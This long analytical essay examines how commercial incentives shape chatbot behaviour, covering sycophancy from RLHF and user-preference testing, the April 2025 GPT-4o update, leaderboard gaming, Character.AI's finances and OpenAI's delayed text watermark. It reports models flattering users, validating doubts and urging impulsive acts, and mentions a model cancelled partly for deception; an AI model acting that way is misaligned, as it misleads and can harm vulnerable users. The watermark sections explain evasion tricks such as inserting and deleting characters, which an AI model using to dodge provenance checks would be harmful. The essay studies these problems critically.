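A developer that hosts its own model can keep changing how the model writes after launch. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company chose among candidate versions, partly by testing which one users liked. People return to a chatbot they like, and some eventually pay for it. Commercial pressure can therefore affect how a model writes even if nobody at the company asks for flattery.

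### From ratings to flattery

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It can learn to do this during RLHF, in which a second program called a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the model's answers. Later, the developer runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions and comparing the groups' ratings and how often they return. If people prefer agreement, a more agreeable version does better in both training and testing.

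Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the training step with this formula:

π_new(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y before this training, and π_new(y) is the probability afterwards. The answer's reward is r(y), β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

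A small preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The usual kind of reward model then scores the agreeing answer higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 5. A model that was almost sure of the right answer, and agreed only 0.1% of the time before training, would still agree less than 1% of the time with β = 5.

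Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so the reward models scored corrections higher more often than not, at least on questions with a known answer. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. This increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

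Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, because people tend to reward answers that repeat their own mistakes. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training the GPT-4o update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

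*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

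A team called Model Behavior, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company called a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

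OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back HH, a version with good scores, because a few experts disliked it. The company launched it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

Users complained almost at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people a week were using one default personality.

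The earlier version, GG, was also sycophantic. It was among "the last couple of" updates in which Sam Altman had acknowledged this fault. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. So the rollback removed the most obvious flattery but left a milder form until GPT-5 became the default in August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. It is not clear from these cases how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but they are why the milder form also mattered.

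After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give experts' impressions more weight, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, partly because the model was deceptive, is consistent with these commitments.

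The April decision is linked to income through OpenAI's measure of success, although no account of the decision mentions revenue and most ChatGPT users paid nothing. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that tracking how often people used it had been controversial inside the company in early 2023. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors who wanted growth. In October, after GPT-5 had made ChatGPT safer, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

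### How much agreement people want

In its defence, OpenAI argues that people come back to a product because it helps them. Its spokesperson told the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". InstructGPT supports this argument, since customers preferred it and it followed their intentions better. A thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong, and people may not read a rude or tedious answer even if it is correct.

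The strongest evidence against treating approval as a measure of usefulness comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 leading models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests came from a web forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was wrong. When readers blamed the writer, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

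In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict felt more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that participants also rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, so a release test based on those ratings would have chosen the version that gave worse advice.

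Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached more reassuring conclusions. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

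The economists also tested whether the market rewards flattery. People rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that somewhat fewer of them wanted to use it again. The economists then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

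The two sets of results are compatible because the experiments compared different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the level found in commercial models with a much lower one, and people preferred the commercial level. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the commercial level with a much higher one, which people liked less. Companies may already have settled near the amount that users like best. If so, a developer has no commercial reason to make its model more sycophantic, but it could lose users by making it as frank as a stranger on a forum. The April incident fits this explanation, since users rejected HH within days and then tolerated GG for months.

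But both experiments were short. People may tire of praise after several weeks, or come to depend on it. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab warns that this is only a correlation, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

Measures of sycophancy can mislead if they count every case in which a model gives way to a user, because the user may be correct. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which models gave way in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

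Users disagree about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions and found that about 10% included positive feelings about ChatGPT's sycophancy or similar behaviour, while 1.3% included reports that it had damaged trust. One defender, who claimed to be a mental health professional, considered affirmation a legitimate technique.

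### A public ranking as a release test

Developers can also use outside websites to test what people like. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows visitors answers to their question from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them. A high ranking brings press attention, and the scores can help a developer choose which of several finished versions to release.

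In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies had tested many versions in private and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor whose models were in the ranking.

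Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper reports two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and a gain of about 50 from 20. They also tested it by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

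LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It argued that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and estimated that even 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that would disappear as new votes arrived. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised to state this policy more clearly, and to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once.

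LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a model's score. The copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a typical error of about 10. The luckiest of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, a lead that corresponds to winning 53% of contests. More votes would shrink that lead.

But the versions a company tests differ, so private testing also finds the one whose style voters like most. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but whether it does depends on what voters can judge. They compare two answers quickly and may not check either, so they can reward confidence, length and charm as well as accuracy. Willison thought LMArena's first replies missed the point that a company that can test dozens of versions and publish only the best has a strong incentive to game the ranking.

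In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score belonged to an experimental version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

Votes can also become training material. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% when the mixture contained none, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The result still suggests that a developer can train a model to please Arena voters without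 making it much better in general.

### Selling a personality

OpenAI tried charging extra for tone with GPT-4.5, which it launched in February 2025. The company promoted the model's natural conversation and emotional intelligence more than its reasoning. The model reached the top of Chatbot Arena within days. Through the API, GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for GPT-4o, so a 1,000-word answer cost 20 cents instead of about 1.3 cents. In OpenAI's own tests, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on everyday questions 57% of the time.

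In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API within three months, because the new GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower price. Visitors to a ranking site can choose the nicer answer without paying for it, but few businesses would pay 15 times as much for an answer that people prefer 57% of the time. GPT-4.5's price also reflected its running costs, so its failure doesn't prove that tone has no commercial value.

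Some people value a model's manner highly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Users protested that GPT-5 was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, which made its personality a reason to subscribe.

The new model was safer, according to a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. In October, Altman said the company had reduced the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

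Letting people choose how friendly a model is partly solves the problem, since no single default suits everyone. But someone who wants constant agreement can now select the friendliest option. Warmer models may also have flaws that users don't see. According to the title of a Nature paper cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

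OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over warmth and style. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% is still several hundred thousand people, some of whom protested again. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to retire the model, since running it for so few users cost money and it had featured in lawsuits over users' deaths.

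### Advertisements beside the answer

In the same week, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labelled the advertisements, placed them below the answers, and kept them away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see users' conversations, and said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

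Even if OpenAI keeps these promises, advertising changes the value of a longer conversation. Suppose computing costs $5 per million tokens, so a 1,000-word answer costs about 0.7 cents, and an advertisement beside it earns 2 cents. Each extra answer to a free user then makes a profit of 1.3 cents, whereas each extra answer to a subscriber on a flat fee costs the company 0.7 cents. A developer that would otherwise want to satisfy users quickly now gains from encouraging them to ask more questions, for example by ending an answer with an offer of further help.

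Anthropic announced on 4 February that Claude would stay free of advertisements, and ran commercials during the Super Bowl that mocked advertising in chatbots. It argued that people tell chatbots private things and should not have to wonder whether the reply has a commercial purpose. It also said that the most useful conversation may be a short one, which is bad for a business that depends on attention. Altman called the commercials dishonest, because OpenAI had promised not to put advertising inside its answers. He also argued that advertising lets people who cannot afford a subscription use ChatGPT.

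Refusing to run advertising cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has a smaller consumer audience. Anthropic also has a financial incentive to favor longer output, since customers billed by usage pay more when the model writes more. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertising, feared that advertising would give the company growing reasons to break its own rules later, though she did not accuse it of having done so.

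Outsiders could look for such an effect by sending the same questions to free accounts with advertisements and to paid accounts without them. Both would need the same model and settings, because sycophancy can vary with how people access a model, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* found.

### Character.AI

Character.AI sold little except conversation, so it is the clearest test of whether engaging text is also profitable. Its users talked to invented characters, often treating them as friends or romantic partners. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021, and Shazeer described the move as the next step in getting the technology to "billions of users", according to Contrary Research.

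Character.AI earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly subscription and had 20 million monthly users by February 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that also brought both founders back to Google. The Information reported in *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* that employees had worried about how the chatbots were affecting children.

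Families whose teenage children had killed or harmed themselves sued Character.AI. In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In a later complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that minors could still use other features, including one that let them set up romantic stories between characters. The ban came almost three years after ChatGPT's launch brought chatbots to a mass audience, and only after lawsuits had made the harm expensive for the company.

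Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) made public the unusually detailed accounts in the chief executive's statement to the court.

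| | Millions of dollars a month |
| --- | --- |
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |

Subscription revenue of $2.8 million a month works out to about 280,000 subscribers at $9.99 each, or 1.4% of 20 million users. At its peak, total revenue was about 27 cents per user a month, compared with 50 cents for computing in 2025. Users' attachment made this worse in one respect, because a companion app's computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out.

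The company stopped developing its own models and adapted open-weight ones, which cut its computing costs. To raise revenue, it added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler argues that OpenAI and Anthropic face similar costs but have been able to raise new money, while Google and Meta can pay for chatbots out of their advertising income. That comparison is less convincing for Anthropic, which had an adjusted operating profit by late 2026.

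In December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the Character.ai app and its models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The app had 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the main bid came to about $1.50 per account. That bid would have covered less than five months of the service's computing costs in 2026.

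## The long delay in watermarking ChatGPT's text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can detect but readers cannot see. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT by 2023 but did not announce its use until October 2026, after European law had begun to require one. Most of OpenAI's safeguards stop its models from writing certain things, but a watermark does not restrict what a model can write. It makes it easier for a teacher, editor or employer to find out where the text came from, which can make the text less valuable to someone who wants to pass it off as their own.

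### How a text watermark works

A language model usually picks its next token at random from the likely ones. A watermark makes these choices depend partly on a secret key. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one of the simplest designs. Software combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them somewhat more often. The lists change at every step, so a word may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and there is no fixed set of favoured words for readers to notice.

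A stricter version bans red tokens altogether, which damages the text. *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Barack", which is usually followed by "Obama". If "Obama" is red, the ban stops the model from writing the name. When green tokens only get a bonus, the model can still write it. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but the writing worse.

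Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens in a text and compare the total with what chance would produce. If a text has T tokens, G of them are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. If γ = 0.5, a passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a typical variation of 7.1. A passage with 130 green tokens therefore has a z of about 4.2. Someone writing without the key would reach 130 or more about once in 75,000 passages. The usual shortcut, which treats z as following a bell curve, gives once in 90,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this shortcut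 consistently understates how often the test flags human writing.

Short texts are harder to test because z grows with the square root of the length. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the example, 800 tokens give a z of 8.5, but 50 tokens give 2.1, which human writing reaches by chance in about one passage in 60.

Editing also weakens the signal. Replacing one token can spoil two checks, because the detector also uses that token to work out the lists for the next token. If someone replaces 50 scattered tokens in the 200-token passage, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to about 117, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.4. A translation or a complete rewrite by another model replaces nearly every token, which removes almost all of the pattern.

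Some texts carry little watermark signal from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct, so a watermark cannot influence the choice. Mathematics, factual passages and most code therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay does.

OpenAI's method probably differs from the green-list design. It grew out of work by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on safety research at the company. In the method Aaronson proposed in 2022, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign each candidate token a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token.

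Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Across many contexts it still chooses "grey" 60% of the time, so this method, unlike a green list, does not push the model away from its own probabilities. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have higher r values than chance would produce.

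### A tool that was ready for a year

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI released a different kind of detector, which had no watermark to check for and had to guess whether AI had written a text. O'Brien and Gecker (2023), in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*, described it as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a cheating machine. The detector was unreliable, and OpenAI took it offline that summer.

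By then OpenAI had a better tool, a text watermark. On 4 August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in The Wall Street Journal that the company had been debating the watermark for roughly two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told them, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The method was 99.9% effective with enough text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024). In 2019, OpenAI had estimated that a detector for GPT-2 would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, so the new tool apparently met the lower figure. But a single percentage does not separate missed watermarks from false accusations, which matter more to innocent students.

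In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% thought such technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not, according to the Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024).

These surveys asked people with different interests. The public includes teachers, editors and others who read AI text without having asked for it. A detector would help them, but they pay OpenAI nothing for it. ChatGPT's users would be the ones found out, and they could switch to a competitor. In Commey's terms, OpenAI bears only a small share χ of the harm from undisclosed AI text, but it would bear all of the lost income if users left.

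The 30% figure does not show how much income was at risk. People who say they will use a product less may not do so, and "less" could mean anything from sending one fewer message to cancelling a subscription. If the 30% were typical in how much they used ChatGPT and had each cut their use by a quarter, total use would have fallen by about 7.5%. Even that drop would have mattered to a company that needed growth to attract investors.

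### How far OpenAI's reasons explain the delay

OpenAI responded on the day of the Journal's report by updating *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It wrote that the watermark survived local paraphrasing but not translation or rewording by another model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete the characters from the output. This works because the random numbers used to choose each word depend on text that includes the characters, so the detector computes the wrong numbers once they are gone. OpenAI concluded that bad actors could easily get around the watermark.

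This is a good reason to doubt that a watermark would stop a determined propagandist, but a weaker reason not to use one against students who paste an answer straight into an essay. OpenAI was also willing to use marks that people could remove. Earlier in 2024 it had begun attaching signed records of origin, known as C2PA metadata, to images from DALL·E 3, although taking a screenshot can remove them.

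OpenAI's second concern was that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a language that is not their own. A commenter on the Language Log post described such a person, a science professor who has ChatGPT draft routine emails and then corrects them. A detector would show that ChatGPT was involved, but a suspicious reader might conclude that the professor had done something wrong. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by restricting access to the detector, so the concern better explains caution about who gets the detector than the decision to leave the text unmarked. It also overlaps with the commercial concern, because customers who fear the stigma may leave.

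The company also worried that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations if people checked large volumes of text. Restricting access to the detector would have helped with this too. OpenAI also said it had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier. That could explain why it started work on text later, but the text watermark was already finished.

Willison argued that watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for any one developer, because a determined cheat could switch to a model that did not watermark. While rivals leave their text unmarked, a watermark on ChatGPT does less good and drives away more of OpenAI's users, so the company's safety and commercial reasons for the delay are hard to separate.

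OpenAI staff discussed the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to look at less controversial alternatives, according to The Decoder. They wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and warned that without one the company's "credibility as responsible actors" would be at risk. No published document shows which reason was decisive. The fear of losing users fits a year of inaction best, because it is the only one of these reasons that would still apply to the watermark if few people could use the detector and nobody tried to evade it.

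### Google's watermark in Gemini

Google hesitated less. It announced in May 2024 that its watermarking system, SynthID, could also mark AI-generated text, and it used SynthID in its chatbot, Gemini. SynthID samples several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which the key helps decide each match. Google's developer page, *SynthID*, offers tools for marking and detecting text this way.

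Google DeepMind applied the watermark to part of Gemini's traffic to test whether it made the chatbot's answers worse. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers. In a separate study, people who compared the two kinds of answer side by side saw no difference in quality.

The results are good evidence that text can be watermarked without making the writing worse. They offer little evidence about OpenAI's commercial problem, because people rating an answer judge the answer itself and may not consider whether a teacher could trace it later. A watermark also poses little threat to people who hide their use of AI as long as few outsiders can run the detector. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so losing some chatbot users would hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI.

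Google's decision did not remove the problem that OpenAI's users had described. ChatGPT still had other competitors whose text carried no watermark.

### The European marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, including all these companies, to make the output detectable by machines as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The Act does not prescribe a method, as Adobe notes. The European Commission's AI Office supplied the details in a voluntary code of practice, whose final version came out on 10 June.

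According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's guide to the code, most content needs at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. This threshold makes statistical sense because, in the green-list example, a 200-token passage gave strong evidence and a 50-token passage gave very little.

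The code also covers detection, since a watermark that nobody can check would achieve little. Providers must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. They must guarantee free access without volume limits to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations. That list does not include schools and employers, the readers many ChatGPT users would worry about most. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their detectors work together, so that people do not have to try each one. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

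About 190 organisations signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Google supported it with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Massin warned that many overlapping labels could confuse the people the rules are meant to help.

Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark Claude's text. It based the watermark on SynthID and applied it worldwide, including to text that businesses buy through the API or from cloud companies, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Raschka, who writes about language models, wondered why it couldn't, since software adds the mark as the model generates text, so Europe would not need a separately trained model. A reader replied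 that the Act may also cover text from elsewhere that people use in the EU.

*Watermarks Without Verification* describes the public reaction as the largest known real-world test of how people respond to AI watermarking. The most prominent complaint was that a watermark would inevitably make generated code worse. Anthropic answered that the watermark has no effect where only one choice is correct, and that in code it mostly appears in places such as comments.

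Some business users had a different worry, that Claude could leave an AI mark on text written by a person. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of a communications team that uses Claude to tidy up a press release. Anthropic said that light proofreading might leave too few of Claude's own choices for the mark to be detected, but that a translation by Claude would carry the mark throughout. One critic, quoted in a TechRadar headline, predicted that Claude was "about to start hemorrhaging customers".

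Anthropic's accounts show no sign of that, since its revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026. But this is a weak test of what OpenAI's users said in 2023, because the announcement came halfway through the quarter and Anthropic was adding watermarks to its older models only gradually. Many of its customers also use its models for programming and agents, so they have less reason to hide that they use AI. Its main rivals had signed the code too, so a customer who left in protest might soon have found watermarks elsewhere.

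### textGrain

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it presented the decision as a response to the AI Act and described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Like Aaronson's method, textGrain uses a key to influence the random choice of words. Such methods can make answers repetitive, because the same key and the same preceding words always produce the same random numbers. Two people who asked for a slogan might get the same one. OpenAI therefore limits the key's influence. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) gives the limit as βH(P), where H(P) is the entropy of the next token, a measure of how uncertain the choice is, and β is the share of that entropy the watermark may use. If β is zero, the text varies as much as usual but carries no watermark. As β rises, the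 watermark becomes easier to detect and the answers vary less.

OpenAI set its detector to flag no more than about 1% of unmarked passages. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that on psychology texts, the detector then found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had been changed, it found only 17% of the watermarks.

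Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and students took 100 of them directly from ChatGPT. The detector would catch 80 of these and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 honest essays, so about one accusation in ten would be false. If the students who cheated changed a quarter of the words and the 17% detection rate applied, the detector would catch 17 of their essays and still flag 9 honest ones, so about a third of the accusations would be false.

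These numbers support OpenAI's decision to keep the detector off the public web, for which it cited "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. Restricting access also makes evasion harder, because someone with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a text until it passed. Anthropic restricts its detector too, although it lets educational organisations apply. In November, Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people had no way to test for Claude's watermark.

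Better detection may be possible. On 2 December, the day the marking rules began to apply to older systems, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* described a watermark that the company could detect 91% to 95% of the time with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the school would wrongly accuse about one honest student instead of nine. The two companies may have tested different kinds and lengths of text, so their results do not show which method is better. Mistral's watermark is also added during sampling, when software picks the next token, so someone who runs downloaded weights with their own software can leave it out.

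OpenAI planned to use textGrain in ChatGPT and Codex only for eligible users in the EU, starting in the weeks after the announcement. API customers anywhere could turn it on for some models, but it was off by default. OpenAI said this let customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". A company selling a writing assistant built on OpenAI's models can therefore offer unmarked text unless the law requires the company to mark it. Anthropic's API customers do not have that choice, so a business that objects to watermarks has a reason to prefer OpenAI.

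### What had changed since 2024

The objections OpenAI raised in 2024 mostly still applied when it announced textGrain.

| Reason for waiting in 2024 | Situation in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Rewording or translation defeats the watermark | Still true; detection fell to 17% after edits to a quarter of the words |
| A watermark could stigmatise non-native writers | Still possible, but less likely while few people can use the detector |
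| Many checks would produce many false accusations | Still true, with a 1% target for false positives |
| Images and audio were more urgent | OpenAI had public checking tools for both by the end of July |
| Users might switch to an unmarked rival | Less likely in the EU, where major rivals had signed the same code |

OpenAI had finished its work on images and audio, and textGrain may be better than the tool it had in 2023. But OpenAI had not solved the problems of evasion or false accusations, and it could have restricted access to the detector in 2024 as well. In an October note added to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company said it was extending its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

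Watermarking is an unusually clear test of commercial pressure because it mainly benefits people who read the text without paying for it. It gives most buyers nothing and can make the product less useful to some of them. By contrast, even a company that did not care about safety might have had commercial reasons to train InstructGPT and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI left a finished watermark unused for about three years.

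The law could have changed OpenAI's decision by forcing it to act or by assuring it that rivals would have to do the same. OpenAI limited the watermark to the EU, which suggests that compulsion mattered more. Anthropic was already marking Claude's text in the United States, and Google had adopted SynthID for Gemini without waiting for the European deadline, yet OpenAI left its American users' text unmarked. OpenAI said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", which is sensible when a tool is unreliable. If that is the main reason, the company should extend the watermark to other countries once it has learned enough, whether or not their governments require it.

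## What commercial value has done to publication and research norms

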